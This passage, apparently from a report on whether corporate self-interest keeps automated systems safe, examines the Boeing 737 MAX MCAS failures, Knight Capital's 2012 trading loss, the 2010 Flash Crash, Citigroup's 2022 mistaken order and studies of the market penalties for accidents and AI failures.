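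Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX program, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, approved the redesign on March 30, 2016. Teal told committee staff in 2020 that he hadn't known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to it. He said he had relied on his engineers, although none of them reported to him directly.

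Some of Boeing's engineers had asked about both weaknesses:

- In December 2015 one asked, "Are we vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures with the MCAS implementation", using the abbreviation for angle of attack.
- In June 2016 a test pilot reported that MCAS kept undoing his adjustments to the stabilizer. The engineer who had asked about the sensor wanted Boeing to look into this.
- Two days after that test flight, an engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which was wrong.
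- Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. "I don't think this is safety", a colleague answered, though he added that a pilot who kept fighting MCAS could gradually end up with the stabilizer far out of position.

Participants in a meeting on June 22, 2016, concluded that no redesign was needed. Boeing later told the committee that its experts and pilots had considered a faulty sensor and repeated activation and judged that crews could manage with well-known techniques.

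These emails suggest misjudgment more than a deliberate gamble. The engineers who dismissed the concerns seem to have believed what they wrote, and someone who thinks MCAS shuts down when its sensor fails has no selfish reason to delay the plane. Different people at Boeing knew different things, and the executives who approved the design knew surprisingly little, so it is somewhat misleading to say that "Boeing knew". But the company could have discovered its mistake fairly cheaply by testing a few ordinary airline crews in a simulator with a false sensor reading and all the alarms sounding.

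### What pushed Boeing to go ahead

Boeing's emails directly link MCAS to the pressure to avoid simulator training. The company had promised airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 NG could switch to the MAX after only a short computer-based course, which the FAA calls Level B training. The promise was valuable because simulators were scarce and an airline might otherwise have to put thousands of pilots through them.

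Boeing had also backed the promise in a December 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, agreeing to cut the price of each MAX by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. By early 2017 Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so the penalty could have reached $391 million.

The penalty was large, but small next to the cost of a disaster. If a disaster would cost Boeing $10 billion, avoiding the penalty was worth it only if that raised the chance of a disaster by less than about four percentage points. Boeing's managers probably thought the added risk was close to zero. The penalty was certain if they failed to get Level B, while a crash seemed remote, and nobody appears to have compared the two.

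In May 2013 Teal sent senior managers a list of risks to the program, including the risk that an autopilot change required by MCAS might lead to more pilot training. A few weeks later a group of employees discussed what to call the software. They wrote that "every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost", because manuals and training would have to change. They worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact", so they decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to the speed trim system, an existing feature that also moves the stabilizer.

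Boeing's lawyers replied in 2020 that employees had repeatedly told the FAA and foreign regulators about MCAS by name and had called it new. The House committee accepts that Boeing did not hide MCAS from regulators and that the software is technically part of the speed trim system. No senior executives attended the meeting. Still, the motive plainly recorded in the notes was to avoid cost and scrutiny.

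In August 2016 the FAA provisionally approved Level B training, which it estimated pilots could finish in about two hours. Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, defended the promise that pilots would not need simulator training. In 2017 he wrote to colleagues about such training, "Boeing will not allow that to happen." When some foreign airlines asked for it anyway, he talked at least one of them out of it. That December he boasted, "I save this company a sick amount of $$$$".

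The training promise also affected other equipment. In 2013 an engineer suggested that the MAX have a synthetic airspeed indicator, which calculates the plane's speed as a check on the measured value. Boeing had installed one on its 787, but managers rejected it for the MAX because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training.

The records also show schedule and cost pressures, but their connection to MCAS is weaker. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room for milestones such as the first flight. Leverkuhn called it an "excitement generator" and acknowledged that it reminded staff of the schedule. After the first flight, Teal received restricted stock as thanks for keeping to that schedule. To save money in 2012, Boeing cut 2,000 hours from testing meant to catch new faults in the plane's electronics. It also considered cutting 8,000 hours of work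 on an engineering simulator. More simulator time might have exposed the problem with MCAS, but no document shows that these cuts removed a test that would have done so.

In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the MAX factory, wrote to the 737's general manager to warn about rushed work, adding that he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing airplane. According to Pierson's testimony, when they met he said the military would halt production over such problems, and the manager replied that the military is not a profit-making organization. The exchange concerned manufacturing, so it is limited evidence about MCAS, but Boeing had a written safety warning from an employee before the first crash and continued to speed up production.

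### What pilots, airlines and the FAA knew

About three hours after the executives approved the redesign, Forkner asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual. He told an FAA official that the software was "completely transparent to the flight crew" and operated far outside normal flight. The redesign had just made this much less true. The official, who did not know about the redesign, approved the request. The committee could not determine whether Forkner knew about it. Leverkuhn and Teal both thought somebody should have told him, but neither was certain that anybody had.

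The decision left most MAX pilots unaware that MCAS existed. It also undercut Boeing's own safety argument, because by 2017 Boeing was relying on pilots to react quickly without training on the system or knowledge of it. The engineer who asked about the danger rating in 2012 had wondered whether pilots would react in time if they had both.

Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, defended leaving the system out of the manuals at the October 2019 hearing. He said that manuals should contain only what pilots need to fly the airplane. Pilots need to know about an automatic system that can push the nose down, so the omission did not meet this standard, though the standard itself is sensible because a manual that covers everything is hard to use in an emergency. Boeing later agreed to add the system to the manuals.

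The airlines also knew little about MCAS. In July 2014 Boeing gave Southwest a 75-page presentation that included two slides on it. According to the slides, MCAS would not operate in normal flight and would move the stabilizer only a little. The presentation predated the redesign, so the slides did not accurately describe the software airlines were flying in 2018.

Boeing also withheld information about a related warning. The MAX was supposed to alert pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing found that the alert didn't work on more than 80% of the fleet, because the software enabled it only on planes with an optional display. The company planned to fix this in 2020 and did not tell airlines or the FAA. It had delivered about 200 planes with the fault by the time of the Lion Air crash. The FAA considered the alert unnecessary for safety, and a working alert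 might not have saved either flight, but Lion Air's manual described it as though it worked.

The FAA should have caught some of this, but it had handed most of the checking to Boeing. Under delegation, the agency authorizes some of a manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans. It had originally kept the approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it delegated those too around the end of that year.

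Delegation has practical advantages because Boeing's engineers know the airplane far better than the FAA does. But it works only if the employees who act for the FAA can put its interests ahead of Boeing's. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39% of respondents said they felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. One employee acting for the FAA had agreed to the plan to present MCAS as an addition to speed trim. At least four knew about the test pilot's slow reaction, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

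Boeing says it told the FAA several times that MCAS now worked at lower speeds, and that FAA staff saw the new version in flight tests. The international review found that Boeing had not updated some key certification documents. It also found that information about MCAS had reached separate groups within the FAA in fragments, so nobody there could easily understand the whole system. Both accounts can be true, since Boeing could have mentioned the change many times without anyone at the FAA realizing how dangerous it was.

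### The months between the crashes

Before Lion Air 610 crashed in October 2018, Boeing could plausibly say that nobody had connected the warnings. After the crash, investigators quickly identified MCAS as a major factor, and Boeing and the FAA knew that a faulty sensor could activate it.

On November 6, 2018, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin warning that a faulty sensor could push the nose down and reminding pilots of the procedure for stopping it. The bulletin did not mention MCAS. The FAA issued an emergency order the next day, after deleting a reference to MCAS from the draft. Boeing described the software to airlines on November 10, after several had asked about it, but they still did not have Boeing's test results.

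In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Officials repeatedly said they lacked the data to justify grounding the fleet.

There is a reasonable case for what the FAA did. Fifteen crashes over 30 years would average one every two years, with fewer at first, when the fleet was small. Since pilots had just been warned, the risk over a few months might have looked acceptable while Boeing prepared a fix.

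But the MAX's own record suggested a higher risk. If the fleet grew steadily during its first 17 months of service, it did as much flying in that time as the full October 2018 fleet would do in eight and a half months. One crash in that much flying suggests about half a crash over the next four and a half months, or roughly a 40% chance of at least one. The true risk may have been much lower, since a single crash is a very small sample and the warning to pilots should have helped. Still, the FAA did not have good evidence that the risk was low enough.

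On December 17 Boeing acknowledged to the FAA that it had not repeated its failure analysis after the 2016 redesign or tested how a combination of failures would affect pilots. But on January 30, 2019, it wrote that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the manual were still valid. It recommended Level A training, the lowest level, in which pilots only read about the change.

A draft internal FAA review from February found that Boeing had broken no rules. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told two congressmen that month that the Lion Air crash was a "one off" caused by poor piloting. He later said that he wasn't familiar with the details of the agency's crash estimate. On March 1, however, the FAA warned Boeing that Level A might not be enough. Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed nine days later, and the FAA grounded the MAX on March 13, after China, the European Union and Canada had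 acted.

These months are harder to reconcile with the self-interest claim than the years of development are. One plane had crashed because of a fault Boeing now understood, and a second crash would do the company great harm, so it had a strong selfish reason to ask airlines to stop flying the MAX for a few months, or at least to insist on simulator training. Boeing probably believed that a bulletin and a quick software fix would be enough. But it was still relying on pilots to react correctly, and one crew had just failed to do so.

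### Boeing's defense

Boeing and the FAA have both argued that the MAX's certification complied with the rules. The House committee largely accepts this, but concludes that the regulatory system needs repair if two airplanes of a compliant model can crash within five months. Compliance is a partial defense of Boeing's conduct toward the FAA, but it does little to support the claim that self-interest keeps automation under control, because Boeing had reasons to care about the safety of its planes whatever the rules required.

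People outside Boeing also made mistakes. A Lion Air mechanic fitted a bad sensor, and Indonesian investigators rejected the photographs he offered as proof of the repair because they showed a different airplane. The captain on the previous flight did not report using the cutoff switches, so the next crew lacked an important clue. Ethiopian Airlines had a MAX simulator, but the captain of flight 302 had reportedly not trained on it. After the crashes, Muilenburg and the FAA's acting head both pointed to the pilots' actions.

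These mistakes contributed to the crashes, but they don't excuse the design. Under FAA guidance, manufacturers should not count on exceptional skill from pilots. Both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s. The NTSB compared the two fatal flights with the one that landed safely and found that the three crews had all responded differently, and none as Boeing had assumed. Boeing's chief engineer for commercial airplanes acknowledged at the October 2019 hearing that MCAS had contributed to the Lion Air dive.

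Boeing eventually fixed the main problems. It redesigned MCAS to use both sensors and to stop activating repeatedly, and in January 2020 it recommended simulator training for MAX pilots. By September 2020 the fleet had been grounded for 18 months, and Boeing had lost far more than the penalty it had wanted to avoid. Boeing made these changes out of self-interest, but the first crash had not been enough to make it act in time to prevent the second.

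### The legal outcome

In 2021 the U.S. Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government over what the company had told the FAA, but agreed to defer prosecution. Boeing paid a fine of $243.6 million, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing Avoids US Criminal Charge in 737 Max Jet Crash Case* (2025). Prosecutors also charged Forkner with fraud, but a jury acquitted him in 2022.

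In January 2024, two days before Boeing's agreement with the government would have ended the case, a panel blew out of the side of a 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died, but investigators found lax controls in Boeing's factories, and the government said the company had violated the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty and accept an independent monitor, but the plea never took effect.

In May 2025 the Department of Justice signed a new agreement not to prosecute Boeing. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion, covering fines, compensation for families, and its own safety and quality programs. It would also choose its own compliance consultant, in place of the independent monitor. The penalty is fairly mild, since part of the money goes to improvements a careful manufacturer would want to make anyway.

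Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the charge on November 6, 2025, at the government's request, but he agreed with the families' lawyers that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", according to FlightGlobal. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, rejected the families' challenge on March 31, 2026. Boeing will avoid prosecution as long as it keeps to the deal, ch-aviation reported. In April the families asked the full court to review the decision (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*).

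The civil courts have been tougher on Boeing. In August 2026 a Chicago jury awarded $29 million to the family of Mick Ryan, a United Nations employee who died on the Ethiopian flight, according to CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family* (2026). Boeing accepted full responsibility for that crash in open court, with Ryan's widow present (Finn, 2026, *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*). Awards of that size for all 346 deaths would total about $10 billion. But few claims have reached a jury. Ryan's was only the third over the Ethiopian crash to go before a federal jury in Illinois, according to Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial*.

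## Regulators' reconstructions of trading failures

The trading firm Knight Capital bore most of the harm when it lost control of its software in 2012, whereas passengers and crews suffered the worst of the 737 MAX crashes. Knight therefore had a selfish reason to prevent the failure. The main source is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them. The order describes the software and the missing safeguards in detail but quotes almost none of Knight's internal messages, so it is weaker evidence about motives than Boeing's emails are.

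### How Knight's software failed

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in U.S.-listed stocks. Some of this went through SMARS, a program that took a customer's order and sent smaller orders to exchanges until it had bought or sold the right number of shares. In July 2012 Knight was changing SMARS so that its customers could use the Retail Liquidity Program, a New York Stock Exchange service for individual investors' orders that would open on August 1. By then the conditions for the failure had been building up for nine years:

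- **2003.** Knight stops using a SMARS feature called Power Peg but leaves the code on its servers.
- **2005.** Knight moves the counter that told Power Peg when it had filled an order. Without the counter, Power Peg no longer knows when to stop. Knight does not retest it.
- **July 2012.** Knight writes new code to replace Power Peg and reuses its flag, a setting on an order that used to turn Power Peg on. The flag now turns on the new code, but on any server that still has the old code it starts Power Peg.
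- **From July 27.** Knight installs the new code over several days. A technician misses one of the eight servers, and nobody notices.

When the market opened at 9:30 on August 1, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to exchanges long after it had bought or sold what the customers wanted. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete but did not pass this on to SMARS. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of stock it had not meant to buy. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of stock it did not own and would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

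This looks a lot like one of Perrow's normal accidents, at least at the start. The old code would have stayed idle if Knight had chosen a new flag, and the reused flag would have done no harm if the technician had updated every server. Even Power Peg would have stopped once it had filled each order if its counter had worked. This combination would have been hard to predict, but Knight could have limited the damage without predicting it, because a system that stops trading when losses or positions get too large works whatever the bug is.

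### The missing safeguards

Knight had several checks on orders before they reached SMARS, but few on what came out of it. The SEC found these gaps:

- Knight did not require a second technician to check new code on SMARS, and it had no written procedure for installing it. Other groups at the firm did have written procedures.
- Knight did not compare the orders leaving SMARS with the orders going in.
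- No automatic stop applied when the firm exceeded its capital limits. The unwanted trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing enforced it. The unwanted positions eventually came to more than 3,000 times that amount.
- Knight's main risk monitor relied on a person watching a screen. It did not display the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.
- Staff had no procedure that told them when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

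Knight also had a warning that morning. Starting at about 8:01, orders for pre-market trading caused an internal system to send a group of employees 97 emails that named SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived, so it is a little unfair to say that Knight ignored 97 warnings. But the information was available for almost an hour and a half before the opening bell, and Knight had no process for getting it to someone who would understand it.

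These safeguards were cheap compared with the loss. If having a second technician check the servers had cost $500, it would have been worth paying for even if it cut the chance of a $460 million loss by only about one in a million. The SEC thought that a double-check could have prevented the episode. Probably nobody at Knight had thought about what would happen if SMARS itself went wrong. It is hard to believe that anyone there weighed the risk and decided to take it.

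### What the staff did

When the market opened, senior employees noticed almost at once that a large position was building up in the account. The account collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where these were coming from. The exchange contacted Knight "within minutes", its chief executive said in *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and De La Merced, 2012).

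Knight left the problem mainly to its technology team, which tried to find the fault while SMARS went on trading. The team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Undoing a recent change is usually sensible, but here it made the losses worse, because customers' orders still carried the reused flag, which now started Power Peg on those servers too.

Nobody at Knight stopped the orders for more than half an hour. Traders at other firms told the New York Times for *Trying to Be Nimble, Knight Capital Stumbles* (2012) that they were baffled, because trading firms normally have a command that stops everything. The article reported that the exchange finally shut off Knight's trading, whereas the SEC wrote that Knight stopped sending the orders. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. If it grew steadily, stopping after five minutes would have saved roughly $400 million.

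The SEC did not explain why Knight stayed connected. Turning off SMARS would have interrupted service to real customers, and employees who thought they were about to find the bug may have wanted to avoid that. That would be a reasonable concern for a minute or two, but not for 45. Knight could notice the failure but not stop it in time, so it did not control SMARS.

### Why Knight wanted to be ready on the first day

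In its order, the SEC wrote only that Knight changed its software so its customers could take part in the exchange's program. The SEC did not explain why Knight had to be ready on the first day or say whether anyone suggested waiting.

Journalists filled some of this gap with unnamed sources. People briefed on the matter told *The New York Times* that taking part in the launch on August 1 would help Knight keep its customers and bring "bragging rights and extra profits". Knight also had business to defend. According to Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012), the exchange hoped to win back trading that firms such as Knight had taken from it. At least two competitors said they had chosen not to write new software for the launch. This is some evidence that firms do hold back, although the competitors were anonymous and had good reason to look prudent the day after Knight's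 loss.

Regulators and the exchange may have made the rush worse. The SEC approved the program only in early July. *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (Gandel, 2012) reported 35 changes to the exchange's trading rules that year and criticism that firms had too little time to test their software. The exchange replied that it had published the details the previous October and that Knight had successfully tested the system. Other firms do not seem to have had similar trouble. Even Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, said the exchange was not at fault, according to Financial Advisor's *BATS Plans Retail Stock Program to Rival NYSE Initiative*.

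Competition probably explains why Knight was changing SMARS in July, but it explains little about the missing safeguards. Knight had left Power Peg on its servers for nine years, and checking the eighth server would not have delayed the launch.

### Earlier mistakes and who paid

Knight had made a similar mistake ten months earlier. In October 2011 it tested its backup systems over a weekend, and on Monday morning one of its trading desks was still quoting prices from the test data. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It then changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders, and the August accident involved a different system. The SEC criticized Knight for reacting to such events so narrowly.

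Knight's owners paid for most of the failure. Its shares lost 75% of their value in two days (Rexrode, 2012, *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital*). Less than a week after the error, six investors put in $400 million in exchange for most of the company. Knight later reported a quarterly loss of $764.3 million, which *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012) attributed mainly to the software. The loss included $461.1 million in trading losses and a $143 million charge for damage to Knight's brand and competitive position. In 2013 Knight merged with another trading firm.

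In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and prices moved by more than 10%. As a result, some outside investors also lost money by trading at worse prices, while others gained from better ones. Knight wanted to cancel many of the trades, which would have taken back the other side's profits, but the SEC refused. *Please Tell the Regulators That There Was A Wall St Created Financial Crash* (2012), by the advocacy group Better Markets, drew attention to this, citing a report in *The Wall Street Journal*.

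Knight had more to lose than anyone else and could have protected itself at very little cost, but it didn't, so externalities don't explain this case. This is strong evidence that self-interest isn't enough to keep automation under control. Knight's owners might understandably have thought they were safe, since SMARS had apparently never failed this way before.

### The Flash Crash

On May 6, 2010, U.S. stock prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, with no news to explain it. That September, staff at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, published a joint report on this "Flash Crash". *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's account at length and also analyzes every trade in the market where the fall began.

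That market traded the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large U.S. companies. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

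This rule could speed up the selling even when few people wanted to buy. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program tries to sell 900. If fast traders then start passing contracts back and forth and volume rises to 80,000, the program tries to sell 7,200, although nobody new has decided to hold the contracts. During the crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times higher than earlier in the day.

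High-frequency traders, whose computers may buy and sell within seconds, could not absorb such a large sale because they never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them. The more traditional market makers, who also earn money by buying from sellers and reselling to buyers, held at most 1,500. Once both groups had bought as much as they were willing to hold, they had to sell again. Shortly before the low point, the high-frequency traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts as prices fell further. Other firms bought the cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

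By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen 5.1% in about 13 minutes, and buyers' standing offers had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the E-mini rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. Some individual stocks swung much more widely. Accenture's shares fell from about $40 to one cent in three minutes and then recovered, and someone paid almost $100,000 for a share of Apple. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels.

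As far as anyone has shown, each firm's program did what the firm wanted. The mutual fund company's program sold at the rate the company had chosen. Kirilenko and colleagues found no significant change in how high-frequency traders adjusted their holdings as prices fell, compared with the three previous days. Each firm could have predicted its own program's behavior, watched it and switched it off, so it controlled the program in the usual sense. But nobody controlled the market as a whole, because what happened depended on how all the programs reacted to each other.

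The Flash Crash is not a clean exception to the self-interest claim, which is about organizations keeping their own systems under control. It is more of a problem for the idea that a market will be safe if each firm is careful. When prices are falling, a trader who sells quickly protects himself but pushes prices down for everyone else. Better control of his own program would only help him sell faster. The exchange could stop the selling for a few seconds because it had authority over all the traders.

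### The dispute over the cause

In the working version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts available at each price before slower traders could. This agrees with the joint report, but the two are not fully independent, because all four economists had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors and the report was based partly on their early results.

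In 2015 the U.S. government accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of also contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel to mislead other traders. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) tested this in *The Flash Crash*, using records of completed trades and of orders waiting in the market, timed to the millisecond. They found many more sell orders in the hour before the crash, as the government's theory would predict. But these were at prices well away from the current one, and on the days they studied such orders had little or no effect on later prices. They judged it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash and thought that the large sale, in an already nervous market, could explain it.

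Aldrich and colleagues' evidence against the spoofing theory seems fairly strong, though not conclusive. Nobody outside the trading firms knows what rules their programs followed, and the researchers could not rule out that some reacted to orders far from the current price. They also found that reports of trades in a major fund tracking the S&P 500 began arriving up to 90 seconds late at about the time the crash started. Prices recovered soon after the system began marking these reports as delayed. They tentatively suggested that traders had pulled back because they no longer trusted their data, in which case the five-second pause deserves less credit for the recovery.

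The large sale is still the best-supported trigger, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the program aimed for 9% of the volume and other people did roughly nine tenths of the selling. The mutual fund company could have predicted that a program ignoring prices might sell at bad ones. It is much less clear that it could have predicted a market crash. If one trader or fund can set off a crash by accident, making the market sturdier may matter more than looking for the culprit.

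### New rules before Knight's failure

Regulators had tried to make the market sturdier before Knight failed. In November 2010 the SEC adopted the market access rule, which requires brokers that trade directly on exchanges to have controls that block mistaken orders and orders that exceed preset capital limits. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them every year. The SEC wanted to protect the wider market and to stop brokers from jeopardizing "their own financial condition", so it evidently did not think that self-interest was enough to keep brokers from endangering themselves.

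The main parts of the rule took effect in July 2011, more than a year before Knight's error. Knight's compliance staff reviewed its controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule, although Knight lacked the automatic stop that the rule required. The staff had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply, believing that he was certifying the controls themselves. The SEC found no sign that the wording was deliberate.

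The requirement to block orders above a preset capital limit is fairly clear, though Knight could say in its defense that the rule was new and that the SEC had not issued formal guidance on it, as WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* points out. Knight paid $12 million in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under the rule, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so it can't have given the firm much more reason to be careful.

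After the Flash Crash, the SEC and the exchanges began a pilot of circuit breakers that automatically paused trading in individual stocks, then proposed extending it to more stocks and funds. They also set clearer rules on when exchanges could cancel obviously mistaken trades.

The circuit breakers protected other investors from wild prices more than they protected Knight from its own error. They did not operate during the first 15 minutes of the trading day, a third of the time that SMARS was out of control. They also responded to prices, while the first sign of Knight's error was a surge in volume. In a statement quoted in the law firm CMS's *SEC* (2012), Mary Schapiro, who then chaired the SEC, credited them with limiting the damage. She was probably right about the wider market, since prices soon recovered and no general crash followed.

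Regulators had also been slow to address the problem that hurt Knight. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office recommended that the SEC strengthen the procedures firms follow before installing new trading software. Gandel found that eight years later the SEC had not updated its policies, which dated from the aftermath of the 1987 stock market crash.

### Citigroup's mistaken order

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed the amount into the box for the number of units, creating an order for $444 billion. The bank's software then had to accept or reject an order more than 7,000 times too large. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority describes what happened next.

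A pop-up showed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode most of them at once. Firm limits blocked $248 billion of the order. A second pop-up showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK. After blocking a few more orders, the software sent $189 billion to a program that would sell the shares gradually over the day. The trader noticed the mistake and canceled the order 14 minutes after entering it. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and an index of European stocks outside the UK had briefly fallen more than 4%. The bank lost $48 million.

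Citigroup contained its error much better than Knight had. Its automatic limits stopped more than half of the order, and other limits suspended $163 billion more while the program was running. Because the program sold slowly, the bank sold only about 0.3% of the original order. This is decent evidence that trading firms had better safeguards by 2022, but a single comparison between a large bank and a smaller broker can't show how much of the improvement came from regulation, experience or money.

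The monitoring teams did little to help. The team that normally monitored such trades was on leave for a public holiday, and the team covering for it did not pass on 284 alerts. A third team's system had filtered out nearly all the alerts it received. That team emailed about the trade 20 minutes after the trader had canceled it, got no answer, and followed up four hours later.

The bank also already had a solution in New York, where its desk had used a firm limit on the total size of such orders since May 2013, less than a year after Knight's failure. The London desk had no such limit. Nothing in the regulators' findings suggests that London had rejected it because of cost or speed, so the bank seems to have simply failed to share it between desks.

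Citigroup's regulator and its own auditors warned it for four years that its controls were weak, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). That regulator is the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms. In August 2020 Citigroup's auditors reported that nobody was checking whether traders had good reasons for overriding warnings, and that mistaken orders might get through and "potentially cause market disruption".

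One of the earlier incidents closely resembled Knight's. In January 2021 Citigroup asked its technology staff to turn off some checks in its order router because another system already performed them. A software bug also turned off the check for duplicate orders. That May the router began sending about 600 orders a second for a single stock. The exchange noticed before Citigroup's risk staff because the disabled check no longer sent them alerts. By the time the technology staff stopped the router, it had generated more than a million orders from one client's request. Citigroup fixed the cause within two days.

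The Prudential Regulation Authority acknowledged that Citigroup had corrected a large majority of the problems its auditors and compliance staff identified, and had kept the regulator informed. But the regulator judged the bank's controls inadequate year after year, and the total-size limit was missing in London when the bank needed it.

The two regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in May 2024, two years after the mistake and after a 30% discount for settling. The fine exceeded the $48 million the bank had lost on the trades, whereas Knight's penalty was tiny compared with its loss. A $48 million loss does not threaten a bank of Citigroup's size, so self-interest gave it less reason than Knight to prevent one.

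## Statistics on accidents, costs and financial pressure

Knight Capital's error nearly destroyed the firm, while Citigroup could easily absorb the cost of its own. Two cases aren't enough to establish what a failure usually costs a company, or how much the prospect of that cost improves safety. Economists have studied both questions, mostly using airline crashes and workplace injuries, which happen often enough to produce useful statistics. Few of these studies concern automation, but they are relevant because the self-interest claim is based on a belief about how companies behave in general.

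### What a crash costs an airline or a manufacturer

Researchers usually measure the cost of an accident with an event study. They estimate how the company's shares would have moved that day given the rest of the market, and treat the difference from the actual movement as investors' estimate of the damage. If an airline's shares normally follow the market but fall 2% after a crash while the market rises 1%, the crash has cost shareholders about 3% of the company's value.

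Airlines insure themselves against most direct costs of a crash, so the main penalty should come from passengers who stop flying with them. *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) found little or no drop in demand after crashes that happened before the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, and only weak signs of a drop after later ones. The total value of an airline's shares did fall, but by an average of only about $4.5 million per crash, or $45,000 per death if the crash killed 100 people.

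These estimates are fairly rough because crashes are rare. The lost demand cost an average-sized jet airline about $40 million in revenue, nearly nine times the fall in its share value. The two figures are hard to reconcile, even though revenue isn't profit, because an airline saves little by flying with empty seats. Even $40 million is only $400,000 per death, which supports the paper's conclusion that the airline's own loss is small compared with the harm to society.

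In *Market forces and airline safety*, Scheraga and Ornstein found large movements in airline share prices after accidents but doubted that these motivate airlines to be safer. They attributed the movements to investors who treat airline shares as short-term investments.

Boeing lost far more than a typical airline does. By January 2020 it expected the 737 MAX grounding to cost more than $18 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines and higher production costs. U.S. agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they judge safety rules. At that value, the 346 deaths come to about $3.5 billion, and Boeing's expected loss was about five times as much.

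The difference probably has a lot to do with what failed. A crash may reflect one airline's mistake, but a design flaw affects every copy of the airplane, and regulators can ground them all. A software flaw also affects every copy. Boeing therefore had enough financial reason to be careful, and others bearing the cost can't explain why it wasn't. But much of its loss followed from the grounding, which regulators ordered only after the second crash. Without regulators, Boeing would have had a much weaker incentive to be careful.

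### Whether markets punish AI failures

In 2023 Google's chatbot Bard got a fact wrong in a promotional video, and its parent company Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value, according to *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of chatbot failures. The mistake did little harm. Investors were probably worried that Google was falling behind its competitors, so the loss is poor evidence that they punish companies for unsafe AI.

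Larger samples suggest that investors do punish companies to some extent when their AI fails. Song, Deng and Wang's *Are companies better off with AI?* (2024) studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that share prices fell. The falls were larger at small firms and in more recent years. Inaccurate results led to the largest falls, followed by safety problems, breaches of privacy and unfair treatment. This order is a little worrying, since a product can be accurate enough to satisfy its buyers and still endanger other people.

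*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reported a much larger average loss of 21%, but from only five U.S. firms. One firm that fell 85% and four that each fell 5% would produce the same average.

*Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, by Marechal, Celeny and colleagues, examines how share prices responded to incidents from 2012 to 2022. Share prices swing more widely than usual after news, and different companies' shares tend to move together. Ignoring either can make ordinary noise look like a response to the incident. After correcting for both, the paper found no statistically significant effect across the market, although earlier researchers had found one. Small estimated losses from AI failures could also disappear after similar corrections.

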